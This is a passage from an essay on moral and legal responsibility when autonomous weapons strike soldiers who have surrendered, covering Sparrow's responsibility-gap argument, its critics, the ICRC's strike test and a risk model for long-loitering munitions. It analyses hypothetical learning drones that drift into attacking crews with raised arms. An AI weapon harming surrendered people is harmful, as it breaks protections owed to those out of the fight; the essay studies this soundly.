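Sparrow's *Killer Robots* turns the problem into an argument against using autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and acted for reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or meant to frighten other soldiers, or sought revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

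1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible for those choices either, if the weapon really made them.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

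Premise 2 depends on the same two conditions as Matthias's argument. Premise 3 needs more explanation, because armies already hold commanders responsible for weapons that go astray. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place and remains responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow agrees that this model may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable.

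Sparrow thinks it is the wrong model for a weapon that chooses its own targets. If autonomy were just unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be less reliable, but armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often. The important point for Sparrow is that the commander's orders influence the machine's actions without determining them. He admits that the exact sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious.

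To support premise 4, Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or give it electric shocks, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if we later discovered it was innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the underlying worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with developing it most fully.

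Some writers reply that restricting a robot or rewriting its code would be a sort of punishment. These measures would be sensible, but a manufacturer that recalls cars with faulty brakes is not punishing the cars, and it is hard to see how rewriting a robot's software is different.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child can make decisions and carry out complicated tasks, so the officer who sends him into battle does not fully control what he does. But a child does not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to be responsible for it. Sparrow thinks robots could likewise be too autonomous for their commander to be responsible for what they do, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. The army could still punish the commander, but this would be unfair to him. Punishing nobody would be unfair to the people the robot killed.

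### Whether the weapon has to make a real decision

Matthias and Sparrow disagree about what creates the responsibility gap. Matthias says it is enough that the people who deal with a machine can't foresee what it will do, whether or not the machine is really intelligent. Sparrow's argument requires a machine that acts for reasons, which depend in turn on something like beliefs, desires and values of its own.

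Sparrow's argument does not apply, by his own standard, to the munition in versions one and two. He says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go awry. The munition matches a shape and a heat signature, and doing this after release does not mean it acts for reasons.

The learning drones are harder to classify because they developed their rule about raised arms from experience, and the engineers did not write it. But they show no more sign of a motive than a spam filter that learns to discard invoices. If an investigator found the altered setting in the software, we would probably ask why nobody had noticed it rather than look for a motive in the drones.

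Unpredictability can excuse a particular person even if the machine is not an agent. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who depend on a display that uses artificial intelligence to mark objects as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and a pilot had every reason to trust it, he may not be to blame for the attack. He fails the knowledge condition, as he would if a colleague had given him a bad map. This does not excuse everyone else, because the people who tested the display perhaps should have expected the mistake.

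A machine that really made decisions would not automatically leave a gap in responsibility either. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That is wrong as stated, because if a general orders his soldiers to shoot prisoners and they obey, both he and the soldiers are responsible. Their decision to obey does not remove his responsibility. Sparrow could reply that the commander in his example never ordered the attack on the surrendering column. That is a better argument, but it makes the commander's responsibility depend on what the commander should have expected, just as it would with a weapon that was merely unpredictable.

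### Whether someone must be responsible for every death

Sparrow gives several reasons for premise 1. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what the reasons were. The rules of war govern people's decisions, so nobody can apply them without knowing who made each decision. And if nobody could prosecute war crimes, armies would probably commit more of them.

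These reasons are good, but they support different claims. "Responsible" in premise 1 cannot mean "to blame", because most soldiers who die in war were lawful targets, and we do not usually blame the enemy soldiers who killed them. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen, and calls them regrettable failures to live up to the principles of just war. He objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

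So premise 1 is more plausible if it requires somebody to be answerable, meaning that a person made the decision and can explain it. That requirement is easier to meet. In version two, the launcher can tell the families that he released a munition to attack any vehicle of that type within a hundred square kilometres, and that he knew it could not detect a surrender. That is a terrible answer, but the families would learn who made the decision and what was wrong with it.

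Sparrow's remarks about landmines support the same conclusion. He thinks part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for who in particular gets killed, and that using them implies that this does not matter. That description fits version two well. But if the launcher used a weapon in a way that showed he did not care who died, he can be blamed for that, so this is no longer a case in which nobody can be to blame.

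This argument addresses the worry about respect better than the worry about prosecution. Families may get an answer even if nobody can be prosecuted, and an officer who knows that he will only have to explain himself may be less careful than one who could go to prison.

### Agent or equipment

*What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) argues that the idea of a responsibility gap rests on confusion about what the weapon is. The weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not.

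Robillard argues that if the weapon is not an agent, people in the causal chain are responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, what harm they were contributing to and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, he considers it an accident, morally no different from an unforeseeable fault in any other equipment. He accepts that an accident leaves a kind of gap, since people caused a death for which nobody is responsible, but he does not find this problematic.

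If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, like anyone else in the chain. It may also have rights or interests, and we might seriously wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight for us. Robillard doubts that autonomous weapons are agents. He would judge one as we judge a social institution, because it makes no moral difference whether software or office workers carry out a set of collective decision procedures.

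This argument works very well for the munition. It also seems to work for the learning drones, if we think of them as a procedure that the army set up and allowed to change. It is weaker as a general argument. Robillard's agent can respond to moral reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests, but something can have one of these without the others. A dog has interests but no responsibilities, and a child has rights long before he is responsible for very much. So Sparrow's comparison with children is coherent, but anyone who uses it has to show that the weapon resembles a child in more than being hard to predict.

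Robillard also worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages designers and commanders to think a wrongful death has nothing to do with them. A reader who commented on his post replied that a practical gap might remain. A learning weapon depends on many people, each only slightly connected to the result, so investigators may be unable to work out whom to blame. This is a fair point about evidence, but it does not show that nobody deserves blame, just as failing to solve a murder does not show that nobody committed it. Knowing that someone is to blame may not help the victims' families, which is a good reason to keep records and assign tasks clearly.

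### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Simpson and Müller take Sparrow's comparison with children more seriously and think it supports the opposite conclusion. They accept that children can create a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old British boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it.

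But they have no such doubt about child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda, armed them and led them into attacks. Simpson and Müller say that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. This example is extreme because unjust killing was the purpose of the attacks, so they add a more ordinary one. Someone who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. Similarly, they argue, the fact that a weapon is almost competent to make its own decisions does not excuse the people who send it out.

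This is a good answer to Sparrow if the weapon was not fit for the job. Its implications for a weapon that has passed a proper test are less clear. When a learner passes his driving test and later runs someone over, we don't blame the instructor, because we can blame the driver. If the drones passed their test and later attacked the crew, there is no equivalent of the driver to blame.

Simpson and Müller distinguish being responsible from being to blame. In their example, a company sells a malaria drug knowing that it will make some patients hallucinate. The company is responsible for those hallucinations, but it is not to blame for them if they stay within the tolerated rate. They say that autonomous weapons will create a "blameworthiness gap" of this kind. They think the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and they conclude that some autonomous weapons will.

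Fairness is hard to judge when the risk falls on people who surrender. Suppose that in an ordinary bombardment 10 per cent of tank crewmen die fighting and 1 per cent die after surrendering, while with autonomous weapons 6 per cent would die fighting and 2 per cent after surrendering. A crewman who did not know whether he would surrender should prefer the autonomous weapons, because his chance of dying falls from 11 per cent to 8 per cent. Yet twice as many men would die after surrendering. The change is fair if fairness depends on each person's chances before the battle. But if people who surrender have a special claim not to be attacked, as Article 41 suggests, saving other soldiers does not obviously make up for the additional deaths among them.

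### Controlling the risk

Several philosophers accept that responsibility requires control and reply that the commander has it. Here, someone controls an outcome if it would happen if he gave the order and would not happen if he didn't. The person who launched the munition in version two did not control whether it struck this particular crew, since it might easily have hit another vehicle first. But he did control whether crews in the area faced a risk from it. We likewise don't excuse a person who drops bricks from a motorway bridge just because he doesn't choose which car he hits.

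Matthias would not be satisfied with this, because he says in a note that statistics about how well a system usually performs do not guarantee that it will make no errors, and so do not help with the question of responsibility. That seems mistaken. Suppose that 2 per cent of day-long searches end with an attack on a surrendered crew, independently of each other. Someone who orders one search will probably not cause such an attack. A ministry that approves 500 searches should expect about ten, and the chance of none is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. Although the ministry cannot know which searches will go wrong, it can be almost certain that some will, and it can choose a different policy.

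A commander who controls a risk is not necessarily wrong to take it. If the risk was small and the reason was good, the commander may owe people an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving blame. So this reply shows that a person is answerable for using the weapon, but we still need a standard for deciding when the risk was too great.

It is also unclear whether the commander is responsible for the deaths or only for the risk. Suppose two commanders launch identical munitions in identical conditions, and one munition kills a surrendered crew while the other hits an empty field. If the commanders are responsible only for the risk they took, they are equally responsible, which the crew's families would find hard to accept. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It is much older than autonomous weapons and arises just as sharply when two people drive drunk and only one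 hits a child.

### Joint responsibility

Ruling out one candidate after another may be the wrong method if several people are responsible together. Miller (2025) gives the example of a soldier who sees a man apparently laying a roadside bomb. Analysts confirm this from drone video, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. They act jointly because each does his part toward an end they all share, and would not pursue it unless the others did too. Each is individually responsible for the killing, jointly with the others.

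Miller thinks unpredictability does not remove this responsibility. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable and used it anyway, they are responsible for the wrongful harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly replies to Sparrow that we can solve the problem by looking at the whole military chain of command.

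The account fits a drone crew better than it fits everyone who helped make a weapon. An engineer who trained a vehicle detector three years ago may share only the vague aim of destroying enemy tanks, and presumably nobody in the vehicle case aimed to kill people who had surrendered. For those deaths, what each person knew about the risk matters more than whether they acted jointly. And if everyone took reasonable precautions, their combined responsibility does not make them blameworthy. Miller himself distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy.

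His more useful proposal may be that armies can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning people's roles. An army could, for instance, order an officer to test every evening whether the drones still recognised surrender. If he skipped the test and the drones attacked the crew the next day, the officer would be to blame for deaths that might otherwise have looked like nobody's fault.

Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation, which would rule out the munition in version two. He is more tolerant of learning weapons if, for example, they do not learn during a mission, have little firepower and a short range, and operate where there are no civilians. One of his examples is trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago. Restricting the weapons to such areas would protect civilians, but soldiers in trenches are among the people most likely to surrender.

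### Whom people blame

In psychological experiments, people have assigned some moral responsibility to robots, and more to robots with greater autonomy. Such results might seem to help decide who is responsible for the crew's deaths, especially on theories that explain responsibility through our emotional reactions. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate about gaps repeats an older dispute about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude.

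But even on these theories, a person is responsible only if resentment towards him is justified, and an experiment can measure only whether people feel it. People can feel resentment that isn't justified, as when they swear at a printer. They may also blame a robot because the experimenter's story described it as "deciding" to fire, or blame the operator because he was the nearest human being, as happened in Elish's cases of moral crumple zones. If most people blamed the drones for killing the crew, that would not show that the drones deserved the blame or that the ministry didn't deserve it.

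The reactions still matter in practice. Some philosophers speak of a "retribution gap" when people want to punish somebody but nobody is suitable. After a well-publicised attack on soldiers who had surrendered, an army might be under strong pressure to find a culprit, and the person who launched the weapon would be an easy choice even if he had done nothing wrong.

### When the drones stop recognising surrender

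In the third version of the vehicle case, much of the blame probably belongs to whoever let the drones keep learning about surrender without checking what they had learned. Soldiers have often pretended to surrender, so it was not hard to foresee that the drones would encounter fake surrenders, or that the software might adjust too far in response. The engineers could have frozen the part of the software that recognizes surrender, and also added an alarm for a sudden drop in aborted attacks.

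Suppose they had taken every reasonable precaution, tested the drones each night, and missed a change that happened in one afternoon. Then perhaps nobody is to blame. We would blame a pilot who did the same thing, which may be why it still feels as though somebody ought to be to blame. But we would blame the pilot because he understood what the raised hands meant and fired anyway. The drones have no such understanding, so when the army replaces the pilot with them, there is no blame of his to pass to somebody else. The deaths seem to be an accident resulting from a risk the army chose to take. If the army should not have taken that risk, somebody is to blame.

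Replacing the pilot with an autonomous drone does have a drawback. Even if the number of attacks on surrendered soldiers stayed the same, fewer would be crimes and more would be accidents. The army could no longer prevent them by threatening to punish pilots, so it would have to rely much more on testing the drones and limiting where it sends them.

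## Long loiter times and wide choice of targets: where the launcher's task breaks down

In version two of the vehicle case, the person who launched the munition could not check whether the crew had surrendered, because at 06:00 he did not know which crew it would strike. Armies want autonomous weapons largely for launches like this. Sparrow remarks that a weapon that chooses among a few targets within minutes is not "very" autonomous, and that much of the military promise lies in weapons that search for a long time and attack targets nobody had singled out. He thinks the central ethical question about weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender is whether letting them search for a long time among many possible targets differs morally from limiting them to a short search among a few.

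Sparrow's main example of a weapon with a long loiter time and a wide choice of targets is an uncrewed undersea vehicle that attacks all military shipping across a large area. The idea was plausible even then, since by 2014 the US Office of Naval Research had said it wanted to make the navy's large undersea vehicle able to fight submarines. In his other example, the officer who fired the torpedo had a particular ship in view, but the undersea vehicle's target may still be in port when an officer sends the vehicle out, and may surrender a week later, an hour before the vehicle finds it. A submerged vehicle that finds ships by their sound would not detect the flags and lights they use to surrender.

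### Time and choice

An autonomous weapon has more freedom after launch if it has a long loiter time, meaning that it can search or wait for hours before striking, or if it has a wide choice of targets. Sparrow is more confident that loiter time matters, and adds choice of targets with a "perhaps". The two often go together, but they undermine the launcher's check in different ways.

If a munition loiters for a long time, the launcher's check of the target goes out of date. Suppose an observer sees a tank firing from under a bridge, and the launcher sends a munition to circle above until the tank comes out. Even though the munition can attack only that tank, the crew may have hours to surrender after the launcher's check.

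When a weapon has a wide choice of targets, it may strike one that nobody checked for signs of surrender. Suppose a munition takes three minutes to reach a column of forty tanks and strikes the first one it detects. The launcher has a clear view of only five. Hardly any crews will surrender during the flight, but some crews in the other thirty-five tanks may have surrendered an hour before the launch.

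The launcher can deal with the first problem by continuing to watch the bridge, if he can still abort the strike. He can deal with the second by finding a better view of the column or by confining the munition to the five tanks he can see. In version two he would have to watch a hundred square kilometres for ten hours, and we have assumed that he could not recall the munition even if he did.

### How the risk grows

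Some invented numbers illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose every crew in the area is fighting at 06:00, and crews surrender at a rate λ of 0.01 an hour, so each has about a 1 per cent chance of surrendering in any hour. (This is lower than the rate in the torpedo example because most crews are not in combat for most of the day.) A crew that surrenders waits beside its vehicle until troops take the crew away, at a rate μ of 0.1 an hour, or after ten hours on average.

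After *t* hours, the chance that a crew is still fighting is e^(−λt). The chance that it has surrendered and is still waiting is λ/(μ−λ) × (e^(−λt) − e^(−μt)). Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio of waiting crews to fighting crews:

r = λ/(μ−λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ−λ)t))

The munition can meet only crews that are still there, so the chance that a crew it meets has surrendered is r/(1 + r). This chance is about 0.05 per cent after three minutes (version one) and 6.2 per cent after ten hours (version two).

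The risk rises more than a hundredfold between the two versions, but then levels off at no more than 10 per cent, however long the munition searches. Sparrow expects something like this, because soldiers who surrender eventually leave the battlefield as prisoners. The limit is λ/μ, so it depends heavily on how quickly troops collect those who surrender.

| Time since release | Troops arrive after 1 hour on average | Troops arrive after 10 hours on average | Nobody comes |
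|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 hours | 1.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| 24 hours | 1.0% | 8.9% | 21% |
| 100 hours | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |

An army may well use a long-range munition because it has no troops nearby. In that case the last column is the most realistic, and the risk does not level off at 10 per cent.

The risk of wrongly striking a crew that has surrendered also grows with the number of encounters, even though prisoners leaving the battlefield limit the risk in each one. If the munition misses half of all surrenders, an encounter after ten hours has a 3.1 per cent chance of ending in such a strike. With 20 independent encounters like it, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.969^20, or about 47 per cent, and with 100 it is about 96 per cent.

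Crews in the same unit tend to surrender together, so real encounters are not independent. In the extreme case, all 20 crews belong to a battalion that either fights on or surrenders as a whole. The chance of at least one wrongful strike then falls to about 6 per cent, but if the battalion surrenders, the munitions will hit about ten of its crews. The average number of wrongful strikes is about 0.6 in both cases, so an army that looked only at the average would miss the risk of killing many surrendered soldiers at once.

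The model also assumes that every crew is still fighting at launch, but in version two nobody had checked this. If the battle had already lasted a day, about 9 per cent of the crews might have surrendered before the launch. Even a munition that arrived in three minutes would then carry that risk of hitting a crew that had surrendered, if it could strike any of them.

### Accepting a small enough risk

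Sparrow describes how someone might defend launching a weapon on a long leash. Under this defence, whoever authorises the launch is responsible for the consequences, just as on a tight leash, but does nothing wrong as long as the chance of striking someone who has surrendered stays below some reasonable threshold. To estimate that chance, the person authorising the launch would need to know how often the weapon fails to recognise a surrender and how likely it is to encounter one, which depends on its role, its targeting criteria and where it operates.

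Comparison with the torpedo makes this defence look quite strong. At the surrender rate assumed for a ship in combat, there was a 3.9 per cent chance that the ship would surrender during the torpedo's forty-minute run. The munition that fails to recognise half of all surrenders has only a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting a surrendered crew at ten hours. Both figures are invented, but a long search need not, in principle, be riskier than a slow torpedo. If the officer who fired the torpedo did nothing wrong, anyone who condemns the longer search needs a reason other than the size of the risk.

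They can point out that the chance is 3.1 per cent mainly because few of the crews that the munition finds have surrendered. A surrendered crew that it finds has a 50 per cent chance of being hit. In version two, where the munition cannot detect surrender, that chance is 100 per cent, assuming the munition hits what it aims at. So a weapon that attacks every surrendered crew it finds could still satisfy the threshold if surrender is rare. That seems a poor way to comply with a rule meant to protect people who surrender.

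The torpedo cannot recognize surrender either, but the officer looked at the ship before firing, and he would not have fired if it had already surrendered. In version two, a crew that surrendered at noon, four hours before the munition arrived, would have been no safer than one that surrendered at 15:59.

### What the attacker owes each crew

Sparrow's first objection is that a calculation about the average target may not satisfy the Article 57 duty to take reasonable precautions. When a weapon can loiter for a long time and choose among many targets, no human has assessed whether the particular target has surrendered, and the weapon cannot reliably do so either. A low overall risk may be enough if the duty is only a general one to limit the number of protected people killed, but arguably not if the attacker owes the duty to the particular person whose life is at stake. Sparrow leaves open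 how plausible the second account is.

If the families of the two crews asked what the launcher did to avoid killing men who had surrendered, he could say in version one that he looked at the crew and they were still fighting. In version two, he could say at most that few crews surrender in a day, which may be true but isn't a step he took to protect that crew.

The objection goes too far if it requires somebody to look at every person before every attack. Artillery crews shell trenches without seeing each soldier in them, and few people think this is always wrong. Perhaps the attacker need only have some evidence about the position each person is in, or some way for that person's surrender to affect the attack. A forward observer who sees white flags along the trench can stop the shelling. In version two nobody had any evidence about the crew, and nothing the crew did on top of their vehicle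 could have affected the strike.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the law of war. SIPRI distinguishes between the view that the law only limits the effects of attacks, so armies may use any mix of people and machines that avoids unlawful results, and the view that it also requires humans to make certain judgements. Someone who holds the first view should be willing to consider the acceptable-risk defence, while someone who holds the second has a reason to reject it even when the risk of unlawful results is low.

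### Denying quarter without meaning to

Sparrow's second objection is that letting such a weapon loiter for a long time and choose among many targets might break the ban on denying quarter. Soldiers who want to surrender may have no opportunity to do so, and the person who authorised the launch knew this or should have known it. Whether that is enough to break the ban depends on whether commanders must keep surrender possible or must only avoid deliberately preventing it, which Sparrow leaves open.

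Attackers have no general duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender. This gives only a little support to the second, narrower reading, because it does not mean that attackers may ignore an enemy who does surrender.

The scale of use probably matters too. Firing one munition with one warhead hardly amounts to conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors, even if it kills a surrendering crew. But if an army used swarms of weapons that target people, the ICRC would expect multiple strikes on soldiers already out of the fight.

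A crew attacked by an anti-vehicle munition can save themselves by leaving the vehicle and walking well away from it. The attacking army could broadcast instructions to do this, which would give it a better answer to the charge of denying quarter, because surrender would at least be possible. But the usual signal of surrender requires the crew to stand on or beside the tank, where they are in most danger, and Article 41 protects them whether or not they heard the broadcast. Nor would such instructions help against a weapon that targets people, because a soldier gives off body heat wherever he goes.

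### Whom the launcher attacks

Sparrow raises another difficulty by asking whether an autonomous weapon is a weapon, like a rifle, or a platform that carries weapons, like a bomber. If it is a weapon, launching it is an attack. Sparrow thinks the launch is most naturally seen as an attack on everything the weapon might strike (its target set). Any unit within range would presumably see the launch as a hostile act. The target set can include targets the launcher never had in mind, such as a vehicle that drives into the area after the launch.

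On this view, the launcher in version two has very probably attacked somebody who had surrendered, whatever the munition hits. If 30 crews are in the target set after ten hours, and each independently has a 6.2 per cent chance of having surrendered, the chance that at least one has surrendered is about 85 per cent. That chance rises with a wider choice of targets and with a longer loiter time, which lets more vehicles drive into the area.

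If the autonomous weapon is a platform, the launcher only sent it out and the platform carried out the attack, so neither he nor any other person attacked the surrendered crew. Critics of autonomous weapons usually allege such a responsibility gap, and defenders deny it. Sparrow points out that defenders of weapons with long loiter times and a wide choice of targets need the gap here, because without it the launcher is implicated in attacking the surrendered whenever anyone in the target set surrenders.

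There seems to be a way out of this dilemma. A man who poisons a village well endangers everyone who might drink from it, but he poisons only those who do. Similarly, the launcher can be said to endanger the whole target set but to attack only the crews that the munition strikes. He is then responsible for the attack on the crew in version two without having attacked 30 crews at once, so there is no responsibility gap. He must still justify the danger to the other 29.

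Sparrow also claims that the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the target set, regardless of how well the weapon detects surrender. This seems too strong. A weapon that reliably spared crews who had surrendered would not have them in its target set, because it would not strike them. The dilemma therefore applies to weapons that detect surrender badly or not at all.

### The comparison with mines

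Mines can operate without human control for longer than any other weapon. A mine may explode years after somebody laid it, whether or not its victim has surrendered or was ever a soldier. States have banned some mines for reasons that seem relevant here. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, and a Hague Convention of 1907 bans free-floating contact mines that do not become harmless within an hour.

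Sparrow expects critics of autonomous weapons to argue that launching one with a long loiter time and a wide choice of targets should be illegal because, as with laying a mine, the person who does it cannot adequately control what the weapon strikes. He expects enthusiasts to reply that modern anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines can distinguish military from civilian targets very well, and are legal even though they cannot recognise surrender. He concludes that the comparison is unlikely to settle the matter.

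The rules on mines probably cannot settle the question of surrender, because states were not thinking mainly about surrender when they wrote them. The 1907 convention was meant to protect peaceful shipping. According to the ICRC, states banned anti-personnel mines after most of them decided that earlier restrictions had not done enough about the mines' indiscriminate effects. States still allow anti-tank mines, but this does not show that they considered what happens to a tank crew who surrender, let alone approved of it.

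Mines are also less dangerous to people who surrender than the enthusiasts suggest in their reply. A crew who stop their tank, reverse the turret and climb out are in little danger from a mine fifty metres ahead, but a searching munition will come to them. The legality of anti-tank mines is therefore weak evidence for allowing the munition in version two.

The older treaties may be more useful as a source of ways to limit what a weapon can do without human control. The rule for floating mines limits how long a weapon can act without control. The Convention on Cluster Munitions limits the number of submunitions. It exempts a munition that scatters smaller ones only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object. In the risk model, both time and the number of encounters increased the danger to people who surrender.

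### Every possible strike

The test in the ICRC's position paper is much stricter than an acceptable average. Before activating an autonomous weapon, the user must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law of war, whoever or whatever triggers them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for every relevant and reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances.

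The ICRC reaches this view because it holds that human beings must make the legal judgements about an attack, and a person can make them only before activation if nobody will intervene afterwards. It also treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. The launcher in version two therefore attacked the crew the munition struck, and that attack began at 06:00, even if their vehicle was not yet in the area. This avoids Sparrow's dilemma in much the same way as the comparison with the well does, because the launcher attacks only the people the weapon strikes but must consider everyone it might strike.

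Version two fails this test. It is reasonably foreseeable that some crew will surrender during ten hours of fighting, and the launcher knew the munition would attack them if it found them.

The ICRC asks only about reasonably foreseeable changes, and says elsewhere in the paper that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A surrender in the last three minutes, by a crew who showed no sign of it, is arguably too unlikely to count. If it did count, the test might rule out version one too, along with most torpedoes and artillery shells. So the test also needs a threshold of probability, which the paper does not give.

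Unlike the acceptable-risk defence, the ICRC's test does not let the launcher offset one possible strike against another. Suppose the munition's search area is mostly open desert but includes a besieged town whose garrison may surrender that afternoon. The average risk over the whole area might be very low, but the launcher would still have to exclude the town or end the search before the afternoon, because he can foresee unlawful strikes there.

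In August 2026, the ICRC repeated its concern about surrender in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the United Nations talks on these weapons. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using them against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are surrendering. It again proposes limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. As we saw earlier, the reasoning behind that limit does not cover a crew who surrender, so a search for tanks could meet the limit and still fail the test of every possible strike.

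### Which long searches might pass

The ICRC does not think its test rules out every autonomous weapon. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it is not asking states to ban them all. At least four kinds of long search might avoid the problem of surrender, though they could fail for other reasons.

The launcher's task is easiest when the weapon searches for targets with nobody aboard, such as missiles or uncrewed vehicles, if it can tell them from crewed ones.

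A weapon like the CAPTOR mine could also search for submerged submarines for weeks without much risk to anyone who had surrendered. Sparrow describes an undersea vehicle that attacks all military shipping. It would not pass unless it could reliably recognise when a surface ship had surrendered, though it might pass if its designers confined it to submerged targets.

Designers might also choose a target profile that people who have surrendered are unlikely to match. The ICRC lists speed among the things a profile can include. A munition that struck only tanks travelling faster than 20 km/h would not attack a stationary tank whose crew was standing on top to surrender, and it would not need to recognise the surrender. However, it would fail to strike many lawful targets, and it might still hit a captured tank that somebody was driving away.

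Finally, the launcher could divide one long search into many short ones. In the risk model, the chance that a crew has surrendered is 6.2 per cent after ten hours but 0.9 per cent after one. If somebody checked the area every hour and the munition needed fresh permission to continue, the risk in each encounter would stay below 1 per cent. The army would need a link to the munition and enough drones to look at every vehicle in the area each time. An army with both might as well let an operator look at each target just before the strike, as the Ukrainian operators do.

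The munition in version two fits none of these descriptions. It searches for ten hours for crewed vehicles, moving or stationary, and nobody checks the area after 06:00.

### Whether the test is too strict

Some states and experts would reject such a demanding test because, according to SIPRI, they hold that the law requires only precautions that are feasible at the time. On this view, the attacker should consider what the weapon is likely to do in the expected conditions, and whether another weapon or tactic would do less harm. If nobody can supervise a munition behind enemy lines, the law does not require it. This is a reasonable reading of "feasible", but as SIPRI notes, it leaves unclear whether "at the time" means when the user activates the weapon or when the weapon reaches its targets, which in version two could be ten hours later.

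The United States took a more permissive view before the ICRC published its paper. In comments to the United Nations talks, the United States (2020) listed, as one use of autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. It evidently does not think a launcher must know which vehicle the munition will hit. It has also said that existing law provides the necessary framework for these weapons.

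The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) questions whether activation is the right moment to apply the rules on attacks. In a passage quoted by SIPRI, it argues that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. SIPRI finds several possible starting points. An attack might begin when it directly endangers someone, which could be when the weapon selects a target or as soon as it starts searching. Or it might begin with the act that sets the weapon going, as the 1996 amended protocol on mines seems to imply by applying its rules to the placement of a mine.

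What a launcher can say in his defence depends on when the attack began. If the attack in version two began at 06:00, he might argue that the crew were still fighting then, so he attacked lawful targets who surrendered too late, like the ship in Sparrow's torpedo example. The ICRC can accept that the attack began early and still reject this defence, because the ICRC requires him to foresee what might change during the day. If the attack began when the munition selected the vehicle just before 16:00, the people attacked had already surrendered, and it is hard to see how the attack could be lawful. But nobody was making a judgement at that moment, so someone who prefers the later starting point has to explain who was supposed to check for surrender. If it was the launcher, he had to do it in advance, which is close to what the ICRC says.

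SIPRI also reports that some states would presume everything within a defined area of heavy fighting to be a lawful target, an arrangement sometimes called a "kill box". This presumption might save the launcher from identifying each vehicle in advance, but the launcher would still have to account for surrender, because a soldier who raises his hands inside the box is as protected as one outside it.

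The critics of the ICRC's test are probably right that it goes further than the law clearly requires. Article 57 refers to what is feasible, and states have not agreed that a user must clear every possible strike in advance. But the critics still need to account for the crew in version two. "It was not feasible to check" is a good excuse for someone who had to act, but it is less convincing from someone who made checking impossible by choosing a ten-hour search with a munition he could not recall, unless he had no reasonable alternative.

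### Sparrow's undecided answer

Sparrow says he remains "conflicted" about launching weapons that can loiter for a long time and choose among many targets. If the chance of striking someone who has surrendered is low enough, perhaps the person who authorises the launch may ethically accept responsibility for the consequences, including such a strike. Yet his intuition is still that nobody should release a weapon that could hit a target months later, whether or not the target has surrendered.

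The risk model does not explain this intuition well. If troops collect prisoners after ten hours on average, the chance that a crew has surrendered is almost as high after two days as after two months. But the model assumes that the war continues as before. There is good reason to worry about months in particular, because over several months there may be a ceasefire, or a whole army may surrender in one afternoon, and every crew the weapon could find would then be out of the fight.

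The other likely source of the intuition applies even to periods much shorter than months. A person who launches a weapon that cannot recognise surrender, and that nobody can stop, has decided in advance that surrendering will not save anyone the weapon finds. If he has just looked at the target and the weapon arrives in three minutes, this decision hardly ever matters, and we can excuse it. But if such weapons search a hundred square kilometres for ten hours, and an army launches enough of them, they will predictably attack somebody who has surrendered.

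Sparrow's uncertainty therefore seems most justified for a better weapon than the one in version two, such as a munition that detects nearly all surrenders and searches areas where few are likely. In version two the munition detects none, and nobody looked at the area before the launch or during the search. Neither the launcher nor anyone else could check for surrender. Unless he had a pressing reason and no better weapon, he should not have launched it, and whoever approved such searches should not have let him. A court would still have to decide whether his conduct was reckless.

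## What courts could do: war crimes, state responsibility and compensation

A court could decide that the man who launched the munition in version two was reckless and still have to acquit him of a war crime. To convict someone of killing a soldier who has surrendered, prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused knew of the surrender, and the crew were still fighting when this man released the munition at 06:00. His state might owe compensation anyway, because a state can break the law of war without any of its soldiers committing a crime.

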